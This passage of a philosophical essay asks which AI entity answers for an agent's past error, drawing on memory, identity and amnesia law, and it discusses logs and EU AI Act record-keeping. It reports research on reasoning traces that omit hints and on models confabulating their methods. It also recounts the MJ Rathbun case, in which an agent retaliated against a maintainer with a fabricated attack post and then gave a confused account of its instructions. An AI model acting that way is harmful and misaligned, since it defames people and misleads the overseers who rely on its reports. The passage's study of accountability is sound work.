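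Someone can be complicit in what a group does. Each member of a team of assassins answers for taking part, whoever fires the shot. Someone can also fairly be criticised for a disposition that another person's act shows. Sebo imagines identical twins with the same habits who both drive home drunk, and only one of them hits a child. The twins' family can fairly ask the other twin what the accident reveals about him. Finally, someone can be liable for another's conduct, as when a parent apologises for the window her child broke, or an heir gives back money after discovering that it came from the drug trade.

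Sebo then compares a person to a country under successive presidents. Each administration has only four to eight years, so it has to build on the policies of earlier ones and think about what later ones will keep, which makes it complicit in some of what those administrations do. Our momentary selves are in the same position, but they have only seconds to act and share far more habits and plans with one another than presidents do.

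Three versions of a story about an unfaithful husband show how the result can vary:

- In the first, he half-consciously looks for an affair at work, at the gym and at the bar. He has one, hides it, and would have another. His self at home shares the intention and is fully responsible.
- In the second, the wish takes hold of him only at the bar. At home he is horrified, but he conceals what happened and keeps going back. His self at home is to blame for the concealment and at least partly open to criticism for the affair.
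- In the third, an unusual trip to Las Vegas brings out a side of him that he did not know about, and he confesses and makes amends. Sebo thinks his self at home is not complicit at all, though he still shares some of the traits that led to the affair and must still take responsibility for it.

None of these men can excuse himself by telling his wife that someone else did it. Memory helps to explain why our momentary selves work together so closely, since each can recall what earlier ones planned, but they are responsible because of their complicity, shared character and liability. If the first husband forgot his affair after a blow to the head, he would still have the character that led to it and the commitments to his family that make him liable for it.

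A drawback of Sebo's account is that, on his assumption that we last only a few seconds, the husband who comes home is never directly to blame for the act itself, only for his connections to it. A wife might feel that this is not enough. One of the forms of liability also includes harm to innocent selves as a by-product of punishing guilty ones, which Sebo concedes we would not normally call responsibility. Still, the argument does not depend on our accepting his assumption. It shows that several of our reasons for holding people to account would still apply if the memory of an act were lost, or even if the agent who acted no longer existed.

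### Losing a memory and losing the ability to keep one

The amnesiac discussed so far has one gap in an otherwise working memory. Other people lose memory more generally, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) shows why the difference matters. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in 1985, and an Alabama court sentenced him to death. After a series of strokes, he developed vascular dementia, a decline in mental function caused by damage to the brain's blood supply. His lawyers said he could no longer remember the killing.

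Under earlier decisions, the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, forbids executing a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from rationally understanding why the state wants to execute him. The Court had to decide how this rule applied to memory loss and dementia. By five votes to three, it held that forgetting the crime is not enough by itself to prevent an execution. The rule concerns understanding, and a person can understand an event he doesn't remember. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, noted that people can understand the Civil War although nobody living remembers it. Similarly, someone who blacked out during a crime and later learned what he had done could understand why the state wanted to punish him.

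The Court also held that dementia can prevent an execution if it destroys the necessary understanding, even in a prisoner who has no delusions. Memory loss can contribute to this. The majority gave the example of someone who has difficulty preserving any memories and so quickly forgets what people tell him about his crime and sentence. The justices sent the case back because the Alabama court might have wrongly believed that only delusions counted, and they expressed no view on whether Madison was competent. The dissenters objected mainly that his lawyers had switched questions after the Court agreed to hear the case.

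The majority's hypothetical prisoner, who has a "black hole" where one memory should be and everything else intact, closely resembles the offender Birch would spare. But the ruling sets a constitutional limit on executions, and a punishment can be constitutional and still undeserved, so the ruling does not refute Birch. By the time of the hearing, Madison's own lawyers had also conceded that forgetting a crime does not by itself bar execution, so nobody was arguing the other side. The ruling is more useful as an account of what it means to understand a punishment. Someone can gain that understanding from other people, as amnesic defendants do when they rely on others' evidence, provided they can retain it.

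This is compatible with McDougal's claim about mercy. Madison might have fully understood that the state wanted to execute him for killing an officer and still have had no idea what he was thinking when he did it. An offender can learn what he did from a trial record, but he may learn little from it about his motives.

A general loss of memory may also affect how someone acts. Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, the memory of events as one lived through them, from semantic memory, the knowledge of facts. Planning and self-control normally draw on mental time travel, the ability to recall episodes from one's own past and to imagine oneself in the future. Some philosophers therefore argue that people who lose this ability lose part of their agency and perhaps part of their capacity for *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. Severe amnesia could bear on whether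 a man was in control of what he did if he already had it when he committed the offence, but not if he developed it ten years later.

Gerrans and Kennett, in *Autonoesis and Moral Agency*, test the idea on an imaginary judge who has lost her episodic memory but retains her legal knowledge and powers of reasoning. She cannot remember any case she has decided. If a similar one comes before her, she weighs the arguments again and reaches the same correct decision, so her rulings are consistent. Gerrans and Kennett accept that many people would call her legally competent. Then they imagine her waking up one morning in Malaysia and asking where her family is. Someone explains that she decided to get divorced, give her money to her children and move abroad. She understands the explanation but has no sense that the decision was hers.

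She lacks autonoesis, the feeling that a remembered experience is one's own. A real patient known as R.B. lost this feeling but kept the memories. He could picture himself studying with friends in a residence hall, but it felt like something another person had described to him. Gerrans and Kennett conclude that someone whose knowledge of herself is entirely second-hand in this way has compromised agency. They are replying to the philosophers Fileva and Tresan, who agree that a moral agent needs to be aware of whether her past actions and future options are consistent with her principles, but doubt that this awareness has to involve reliving or imagining anything.

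Experiments with patients give some support to those who doubt that responsibility requires memory. A man known as K.C. lost his episodic memory after a motorcycle accident and could not imagine his own future either. In a 2012 experiment by Kwan, the philosopher Carl Craver and colleagues, he chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. His choices were as consistent as those of healthy people, and he gave about as much weight to the future as they did, even though he could not imagine how he would use the money. Craver and colleagues later gave moral dilemmas to people with similar damage and found that they could still make moral judgements, and that vividly imagining themselves in the situation swayed them much as it sways others.

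These findings rule out the idea that people without episodic memory live entirely in the present. They are less informative about the judge in Malaysia. Choosing between two sums of money takes a moment, whereas someone who has resolved to stop drinking must connect tonight's temptation with a decision she made in March. A patient who can make the choice might still be unable to keep the resolution. There are also very few such patients, and their injuries differ.

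### Four claims about memory

Locke's original claim that memory makes someone the same person fails, because it leads to a contradiction in Reid's example of the officer. The version with overlapping memories avoids this contradiction and may be true. But it does not support the idea that we are responsible only for what we remember, because it makes the general the same person as a boy whose theft he has forgotten.

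The claim that an offender deserves punishment only for what he remembers has not quite been refuted, but it is hard to defend. Its defenders have to explain why a hero who forgets her act still deserves her medal, and they can account for the thief and his pill only by making an exception that conflicts with their own rule. McDougal's appeal to mercy explains most of what made the claim attractive. It also lets judges be lenient with an amnesiac while acknowledging that he did wrong.

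Understanding blame requires a different kind of memory from the one Locke had in mind. The offender needs to know what he did and why people hold it against him. He can learn both from others, but he then has to remember them long enough to follow the accusation, reply to it and recognise the punishment as a response to his act. A man who cannot remember one evening can do all this, but he may not be able to if he forgets every conversation within minutes.

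Self-control over time also depends on memory to some degree. Nobody can keep a resolution if he retains nothing of it when tempted. But K.C.'s choices suggest that a person can take the future into account without being able to picture himself in it, and the judge's rulings would stay consistent because she still knows the law. It is still unclear how much a person loses when he no longer feels that a past decision was his own. The answer affects how fit he is to act from now on, but not his responsibility for what he did before the loss.

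## Which entity answers: model, session, persona or agent with its files

When a court tries a man who has forgotten his crime, it can still identify him because he has the same body. The shop's agent has no body, and several things could be what misled the customer on Monday, including the session, the model's weights and the agent's notes. The session has since ended, while the weights went on producing answers for other people and the notes stayed on a disk.

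In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of the things associated with a language model, if any, we should count as a single mind. They call this the individuation problem. They point out that responsibility raises a similar question, because we hold individuals responsible for what they did and not for what others did.

### The candidates

The hardware is the easiest candidate to rule out, because a single conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California, and each server handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* compares a chatbot to an online shopping basket, which a customer can rely on even though no single machine contains it.

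That leaves four candidates:

- The weights, which produce every answer the agent gives, and may do the same for thousands of other businesses.
- The session that began when the customer wrote on Monday and ended when she left.
- The persona, a recurring character with a name and a manner. Suppose the shop's instructions call it Max.
- The assembled agent, made up of the weights, the shop's instructions, the stored notes, and the credentials that let it look up orders and issue refunds.

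In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours something close to the session: he thinks we talk to a "thread", a virtual entity bound to the memory of one conversation. A thread continues even if a different model takes over halfway through. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the model itself partly because it behaves too differently in different settings to have one character. The weights behind Max, for example, may also be generating a villain's dialogue for a novelist.

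### Four test cases

This table shows whether each candidate would be the same one that acted on Monday.

| Case | Weights | Session | Persona | Assembled agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sessions run at once | Same | Different | Same | Same, if they share notes and accounts |
| A second agent receives a copy of the notes | Same, if it uses the same model | Different | Same only if the shop copies Max too | Unclear: there are now two |
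| A new model reads the old notes | Different | Different | Same, if the new model can play Max | Mostly the same |
| The old model has lost its notes | Same | Different | Same | Same, with a gap in its records |

In the first case, one session tells the customer that her repair is not covered, while another tells her neighbour that the same repair is covered. If the weights are responsible, a single entity gave both answers and could not have noticed the contradiction, since neither session can read the other's context. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems might understand their own identity, similarly notes that an AI that identifies with its model can no longer be aware of everything it is doing at once.

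In the second case, the shop opens another branch and gives the agent there a copy of Monday's notes. The new agent reads "review promised by Friday" as the old one would, but it promised nothing. Butler's objection to Locke applies here, because we need to know which agent dealt with the customer before we can tell whose record this is. If having the notes were enough, anyone could make an innocent agent guilty by giving it a copy of them.

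In the third case, the shop changes its model on Wednesday and keeps everything else. This is a version of the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. The promise survives, and the new model can keep it. But if the old weights caused the agent to misread the warranty, correcting the new model would be pointless.

The new model also lacks the old one's plans. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". Before it began the line, it had formed an internal representation of "rabbit", which guided what it wrote. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would receive those two words but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin think a conversation that changes models contains two minds in succession, whereas Chalmers would say one thread continues.

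In the fourth case, the shop deletes the notes. The agent can still issue refunds and is still likely to misread warranties. If the deletion made it a new agent, the shop could get rid of any complaint by deleting a file. Having the notes is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being the agent that acted, as Reid concluded about human memory.

### Why copying is a problem for identity

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans a traveller, destroys his body and builds an exact replica elsewhere, with all his memories and character. As *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) explains, Parfit thinks this psychological continuity matters more than whether the replica is strictly the same person. The reason becomes clearer if the machine makes two replicas:

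1. Each replica is continuous with the traveller in exactly the same way.
2. If continuity were enough for identity, the traveller would be the same person as the first replica and also the same person as the second.
3. The two replicas would then be the same person as each other.
4. But they are two people. One can be asleep while the other is awake.

A traveller can be continuous with several replicas but identical to at most one. If continuity amounted to identity only when there was a single replica, whether the first replica is the traveller would depend on whether a technician had made a second, which seems irrelevant to anything the traveller should care about.

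Developers routinely copy AI agents, which nobody can do to a person. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that developers can copy the weights alone, the weights and instructions, or the entire conversation so far. Users also create branches. *The Artificial Self* notes that most companies serving advanced models let users return to an earlier point in a conversation and continue differently.

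Suppose the shop saved Monday's session and on Thursday started ten new sessions from the saved copy. If none of them inherits responsibility, copying becomes a way to escape it. Excluding all ten also seems arbitrary. If there were only one continuation, there would be a strong case that it was the agent that dealt with the customer, and starting nine more doesn't weaken its connection to Monday's session.

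All ten could inherit responsibility without entitling the customer to $2,400, because the law already lets a creditor collect a shared debt from any of the people who owe it, but only once. The duty to review her case could work the same way. Punishment is harder to share because, if an AI can suffer at all, punishing ten branches would cause ten times the suffering for one wrong answer.

So it makes sense for every branch to inherit the duty to explain and repay, but this doesn't show that every branch deserves punishment. *Algorithmic Idealism II* takes Parfit's view to allow something similar, with responsibility passing to anyone who has enough continuity with the wrongdoer, even if they are not strictly identical. After the split, the branches act separately, so if one of the ten insults the customer on Friday, the other nine have not done so. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a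 Mind* (2026) argues that two copies with separate physical histories are distinct bearers of liability, in the paper's causal sense of the word, even if they began with identical information.

### Blaming the single session

In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy leans towards holding the individual session responsible, because models have only a loose identity that can differ between sessions and they remember little or nothing from one conversation to the next. The essay compares blaming one session for another's act to blaming you for what another version of you did in a parallel world. That seems fair if the worlds are very similar, but not if they split long ago.

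The philosopher Jonathan Birch (not the Birch who wrote *Memory and Punishment*) doubts that even a session is a single thing. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a model's processing to the next, and that this is too little to make a lasting individual. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this leaves out most of the connection, because a model also stores intermediate results for each piece of text it reads or writes and draws on them later. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, produces its 101st piece of text, it draws on the first hundred through 64,000 separate links. Some of these links carry plans, as in the rhyming example. Separate sessions do not normally share such links, which is a point in favour of timfduffy's choice.

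The drawback of holding only the session responsible is that it has usually ended by the time anyone complains. A customer who returns on Thursday to complain about Monday's session will be talking to a different session, which had no part in what happened.

It may be possible to restore the session that was responsible. If the same model rereads a complete transcript, it rebuilds almost exactly the internal state it had before. Beckmann and Butlin say we could regard the restored session either as a new individual that has reconstructed its predecessor's history or as the original one resuming after an interruption. On the second view, the shop could restore Monday's session to answer the complaint, provided it had kept the whole transcript and the model was still available. But it could also restore the session twice, and we would again have to decide which branch was responsible.

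Another reply is that the weights persist, and with them many of the agent's dispositions. Thursday's session did not mislead the customer, but it may well be disposed to do the same. It is like Sebo's second twin, who drove home drunk and happened not to hit anyone. It could truthfully say "I would have told you the same thing", though not "I told you that". Such a disposition is enough for what Shoemaker calls attributability, and *This Is So Claude!* (2026) likewise considers how we can recognise an AI's character without identifying the same individual again. A later session can therefore acknowledge a flaw as its own and accept correction for it, even though it did not mislead the customer.

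How much responsibility Thursday's session has to take for Monday's error depends on how consistently the agent makes that error. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) emphasises that a model may answer the same question differently each time, and that a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. The shop could put the customer's question to the agent a hundred times, a test no employer can run on a human clerk. If the agent answered wrongly ninety times, the flaw would lie in something the sessions share, either the weights or the shop's instructions. If it answered wrongly only once, Monday's error would be more like a slip, and Thursday's session would have little responsibility for it.

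### Whether the persona can answer

As far as the customer is concerned, Max told her something false and should put it right. She probably doesn't think about weights or sessions.

Beckmann and Butlin describe a study in which researchers had three models play 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. A small number of dimensions explained most of the differences between roles. The main one ran from roles similar to the default helpful assistant, such as a teacher or a librarian, to roles such as a ghost or a demon. Beckmann and Butlin think this makes it a serious possibility that the same mind is present whenever a given model adopts a given persona, even across conversations. If so, the Max who answers on Thursday could be the same mind as the Max who answered on Monday, though they regard the question as open.

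Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, sets out what a system would need in order to remain the same interlocutor over time. There are five requirements, which the paper calls axes:

- Situated memory: it retains important facts, knows when it learned them and recalls them when they matter.
- Goal persistence: it keeps its aims until it completes or openly revises them.
- Autonomous self-correction: it notices its own errors, and its corrections last.
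- Stylistic and semantic stability: it keeps its manner and its positions unless it has a reason to change them.
- Persona and role continuity: it keeps its declared identity and stays within the limits of its role.

Natangelo considers each of the five requirements necessary and none sufficient. To illustrate the third, he imagines a user with favism, an inherited condition that makes some drugs dangerous. The system suggests aspirin, the user objects, and the system then suggests an antibiotic with the same risk. The correction has changed one answer but has not become a standing rule. Natangelo argues that no stateless model can meet all five requirements, however large it is. The paper offers no scoring method or pass mark, so this claim rests on an argument about how such systems work rather than on test results.

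The five axes describe an agent that people could rely on, and the third is close to what the shop needs to guarantee that the failure will not recur. They are less useful for deciding who did something. A man who changes his aims, opinions and job still owes the money he borrowed. Two copies of the same agent could both meet all five requirements even though only one of them had spoken to the customer.

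### An agent that stopped being Paul

A persona can also disappear while the record of the conversation remains. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigates an incident involving Paul, an OpenClaw agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, Paul's user greeted it on Discord. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and denied that it could message the user there.

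The agent had just been through a series of OpenClaw's automatic heartbeat checks. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these had gradually displaced the persona, but 46 trials with the persona's instructions in place, including an exact replay of the incident, produced no failures. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which included Paul's persona in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) only on the first turn. On later turns the model had the whole conversation but no instruction to be Paul.

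Fraile Navarro then ran 40 sessions with this fault and 20 in which the software supplied the persona on every turn. Each session had 1 to 15 heartbeats before a human greeting. Something went wrong in 37 of the 40 faulty sessions and in none of the other 20. In 31 of the 37, the agent dissociated itself from Paul. Failures were no more common after 15 heartbeats than after one.

Losing the instructions did not always end the persona. In 20 sessions, a human exchange full of details about Paul replaced the heartbeats, and the agent never dissociated itself from him. Restoring the instructions also brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro first tried it.

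Some agents seemed to recover when they had not. When the user contradicted the agent, as the real user had done, 13 of the 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation. In follow-up trials, Fraile Navarro asked agents that had seemed to recover in this way "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest identified primarily as Claude, the model's default identity. All 17 agents that had kept their instructions answered as Paul. These figures use a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after the scorers disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another variation, the greeting left out Paul's name, and all ten agents chatted normally but said they were Claude when asked.

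The study covers one model and one software setup, and what an agent calls itself doesn't prove what it is. But it shows that an agent can read a good record of earlier acts and still not treat them as its own. In one failed recovery, the agent dismissed the user's correction as "Still a conversation between [the user] and Paul". Likewise, the shop's customer could complain to an agent that has every word of Monday's exchange in its context but believes it was someone else's.

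A smaller experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests the same thing. After a model had drifted into claiming to be conscious during a conversation, they altered the internal results it had stored from its earlier replies but left the text of the conversation unchanged. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the change and a "language model" all ten times after.

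### What would make it one agent

Even a perfectly consistent persona might not be enough for accountability. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* accepts that personas can show consistent traits across sessions, but denies that this gives them the persistent identity that accountability requires. A single model can have billions of short-lived, overlapping instances, each able to adopt a range of personas. The refund case supports this conclusion. If two shops used the same model and both called their agent Max, the agents would have the same character, but the customer would have a complaint against only one of them.

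The paper suggests that persistent identity might be easier to establish for certain robots. The robot's own hardware would have to hold its long-term memory and do all its thinking, serve no other system, and be impossible to back up. These conditions remove most of the puzzles above, since such a robot could not run two sessions on separate machines or pass its memories to a copy. But *The Artificial Self* warns that confining AI systems to a single continuous existence would mean giving up much of our power to test and monitor them, and the ability to have one model do many tasks at once.

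The shop's agent is more like a company than a robot. Perrier and Bennett observe that human identity rests on a body and a unified mind, while a corporation's rests on stable institutions such as the law. Like a corporation, the assembled agent has no natural boundary, but the shop can give it one by deciding which sessions share the notes, who may copy them and which accounts the agent can use. It remains a single agent only as long as the shop keeps that boundary in place. Arbel and colleagues propose that the law set such boundaries through companies run by AI. Until it does, the assembled agent is the most practical entity for the customer to hold accountable, because it can keep the record, carry out the review and refund the $240.

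## Answering for the past from logs and retrieved records

Even if the shop treats its assembled agent as a single entity, the session that replies on Thursday does not remember Monday's conversation. Anything true it says about that conversation has to come from a record or from working the matter out again.

Cranefield and Oren use Schillemans's division of accountability into phases of information, debate and judgement. In the refund case, these phases correspond to four questions the customer might ask: what the agent did, why it did it, whether it stands by that decision, and what it will do now. Cranefield and Oren add that an artificial agent may have to decide beforehand what information to preserve, based on which of these questions it will have to answer.

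### Four questions about Monday

Thursday's session might have an action log, notes retrieved from memory, or a saved reasoning trace, the text where many models work through a problem before they reply. If it has no record, the same model can still reread the warranty and make a fresh judgement.

| Question | Action log | Saved reasoning trace | Retrieval memory | Fresh judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
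| What did you do? | The words sent, when, and which files the agent opened | What the model planned to do | Whatever Monday's session noted | Only a guess |
| Why? | What the agent had read, which narrows the possibilities | The reasons it wrote down, which may be incomplete | A reason, if it noted one | A reason it might have had |
| Do you stand by it? | Nothing | Its view on Monday | Its view on Monday | A real answer |
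| What will you do now? | What is still outstanding | Any plan it had made | The promise, if a search finds it | A decision, which someone must then store |

Suppose the log shows that in Monday's session the agent opened the warranty for an older version of the product and then told the customer that her repair was not covered. This is a more exact account of what the agent did than most people could give of their own actions from memory. It also helps explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, since reading the wrong document is an obvious way to get one. The agent's own note is much less useful because it doesn't mention any document.

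The third question is about what the agent thinks now, so no record can answer it. But Thursday's session can read the correct warranty and conclude that Monday's answer was wrong, just as an employee can disown a mistake in a file she has taken over from a colleague. The session can do this without remembering Monday, but some care is needed because it runs on the same weights and may misread the warranty again, and because language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The admission would be more credible if the session made it before reading the complaint.

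In version A of the case, nothing carries over, so the agent has only its fresh judgement. It can tell the customer whether her repair is covered, but not whether it told her otherwise on Monday. If she took a screenshot of Monday's conversation, she can show it to the agent in place of the shop's missing record.

### A defendant with no memory of the robbery

Courts have had to decide how far outside evidence can make up for a defendant's lack of memory. In *Wilson v. United States* (D.C. Cir. 1968), police chased a stolen car until it hit a tree, and found Robert Wilson inside, unconscious with a fractured skull. Two men had just robbed the car's owner at gunpoint and held up a pharmacy. The government accepted that Wilson had permanently lost all memory from the afternoon of the robberies until he regained consciousness three weeks later. His mind was otherwise sound. A judge convicted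 him, and he appealed, arguing that his amnesia had denied him a fair trial.

The appeals court refused to treat amnesia as an automatic bar to trial. Before the trial, a judge should predict whether the defendant will be able to play his part in it. Afterwards, the judge should make written findings on whether he actually could, considering six factors:

- how far the amnesia affected his ability to consult and help his lawyer;
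- how far it affected his ability to testify;
- how far the defence could reconstruct the evidence from outside sources, including evidence of any reasonably possible alibi;
- how far the government helped with that reconstruction;
- how strong the prosecution's case was, and especially whether it ruled out every reasonable hypothesis of innocence;
- any other facts that bear on whether the trial was fair.

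If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge had to presume that he would have. The court sent the case back for these findings.

Judge Leventhal would have upheld the conviction. He saw little difference between Wilson and a man too drunk to remember his crime, and thought either could rightly answer for what he did if the evidence of it was clear. Judge Fahy dissented, saying the trial was much like trying Wilson in his absence, because he could give his lawyer no facts about the period in question. The reconstruction was weakest on what had happened between Wilson and his companion, who died in the crash. Leventhal acknowledged that Wilson might have testified that the companion forced him to take part. He thought this possibility alone was not enough to prevent a conviction, but no search of the wreckage could have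 ruled it out.

Later courts have also decided amnesia cases on their individual circumstances. In *United States v. Swanson*, the court noted that every court to consider the question had declined to hold that amnesia alone makes a defendant incompetent to stand trial. According to *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial*, the Seventh Circuit later rejected *Wilson*'s two-step procedure, but its list of factors still included reconstruction of events from outside sources and access to the government's files.

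The *Wilson* factors suit the refund case well, though Wilson lost his memory by accident and the state held most of the evidence against him. The shop, by contrast, chose how much its agent would retain and also holds the log, so it should have the duty to help with reconstruction. If the records are missing, the presumption should favour the customer. Fahy's dissent supports this by quoting a law journal's view that amnesia can be voluntary if it results from conduct the person knew would probably cause it, and running an agent with no storage fits that description.

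### Real reasons and invented ones

A saved reasoning trace may offer what Wilson's lawyers lacked, a record of what the agent was thinking at the time, but that record can be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, then checked whether the trace mentioned the hint in cases where it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a long trace isn't necessarily complete.

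A model's later explanation of its own work can also be wrong because it describes a method the model didn't use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Apparently, the model had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition.

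Thursday's session could make the same kind of mistake. If asked why it gave the wrong answer, it might say that it had overlooked an exception in the small print, because shop assistants usually explain such errors that way. If the log shows that Monday's session opened the wrong document, that explanation is false. People also invent reasons for their choices. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, volunteers chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most failed to notice and explained why they had chosen that face.

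Models can sometimes describe themselves accurately. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues used example decisions to train models to give particular weights to considerations such as natural light and quiet when choosing a flat. The models could then report those weights with some accuracy, though the examples had never stated them. A later session might therefore be able to report general tendencies of the agent that the shop's manager doesn't know about. This would help explain a repeated error, but not a single slip on Monday.

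A complete transcript may also be more useful than notes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey put an unrelated word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. If Lindsey had also planted the corresponding concept in the model's earlier internal activity, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model checked the word against its earlier internal states as well as the text. The ability was unreliable, but a later session of the same model can largely rebuild those states by rereading the full transcript, which it can't do from a one-line note.

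An agent can't be relied on to recognise its own writing either. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 could distinguish its own text from that of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found that only four ever named themselves as the author of a text, and that accuracy was rarely better than chance. If someone gave Thursday's session a forged transcript, it might well apologise for something it never said. The agent that had stopped being Paul made the opposite error when it read a genuine conversation and took it for someone else's. The shop therefore has to establish where a transcript came from by other means, such as controlling who can write to the log.

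### Otto's notebook

So far, the agent has used records much as a stranger would. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a record can sometimes be part of a person's own memory. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he too believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up.

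Clark and Chalmers do not think Otto believes everything he could look up. They count the entries in his notebook as beliefs because the notebook meets four conditions: he always has it and regularly consults it, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically trusts what he finds, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. They are less certain that the last condition is necessary.

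An OpenClaw agent meets the first condition only in part. Its SOUL.md file is even more constantly available than Otto's notebook, but its other notes reach the context only in some sessions. The agent could therefore count as remembering a note about the customer in one conversation but not in the next. It can easily access text already in its context, but it may not find notes it has to search for.

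Agents often meet the condition of automatic trust too readily. A session that reads "repair not covered" may repeat it without checking, whereas Otto might at least see from his shaky handwriting that he wrote an entry on a bad day. Past endorsement is the hardest condition to assess. Monday's session presumably accepted what it wrote, so its note meets the condition if Monday's session and Thursday's were the same agent. It is less clear that an automatic summary meets it, and a line that the owner added without the agent's involvement does not.

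Other people can often edit an agent's files. Suppose a neighbour falsely writes in Otto's notebook that he borrowed $240 from her. He will sincerely acknowledge the debt and may pay it. The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised this kind of worry about the extended mind in 2004. He pointed out that outside stores of information are often in shared spaces where others can tamper with them, so people need to be more careful with them than with their own memories. But if Otto checked every entry before relying on it, he would no longer trust the notebook automatically, and it would be less like a memory.

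The shop's agent must be able to write its own notes, and must generally trust them, to act smoothly on what it learned on Monday. But for a forum to rely on a record, neither the agent nor the manager should be able to change it unnoticed. It therefore makes sense to keep both the agent's notes and a separate, protected log, and to compare them. If the log shows a promise to review the case and the notes don't, someone should ask who removed it.

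### What European law requires companies to keep

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications and to monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, they must at least include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

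Article 19, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the company that provides the system to keep any of these logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law sets a different one. The European Commission's *Article 26* summary gives the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

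None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were running late. They will start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

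The law uses logs to make people and organisations answerable. The Act places the duties to keep records on companies and public bodies, and it doesn't require a system to be able to read its own log. The EU's AI Office can order operators of the systems it supervises to explain how those systems work and to retain documents, and it can fine operators that don't comply. This resembles version B of the refund case, where the manager can find out what happened but the agent can't.

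The usual logs may be inadequate even for that purpose. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that inputs, outputs, timestamps and tool calls reveal little about how people and systems worked together, including who delegated a task and whether anyone exercised oversight. The shop's log might show that a manager opened Monday's conversation, but not whether she read it or assumed checking it was someone else's job. The shop's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk under the Act, and even if it did, a customer who discovered the mistake after a year might find that the shop had lawfully deleted the log.

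### The MJ Rathbun case

The OpenClaw agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 left detailed public records of what it did, but very little to show why. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then researched his past work and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised but left the post online.

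Shambaugh used records from GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to reconstruct the agent's activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, because nobody could work that long alone. It is weaker evidence about who decided to attack him, since the operator could have sent an instruction at any time.

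The agent's own account was unreliable. In one comment, it said that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and gave it little weight.

After six days, the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a kind of social experiment. The operator claimed to have sent mostly replies of five to ten words, including instructions to answer comments without asking first, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "These files are your memory." It contained instructions not to stand down when the agent was right and to inform its user of any changes to the file. But the operator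 did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had been added or altered, so neither the agent nor its operator could say who had written some of the instructions that may have led to the attack.

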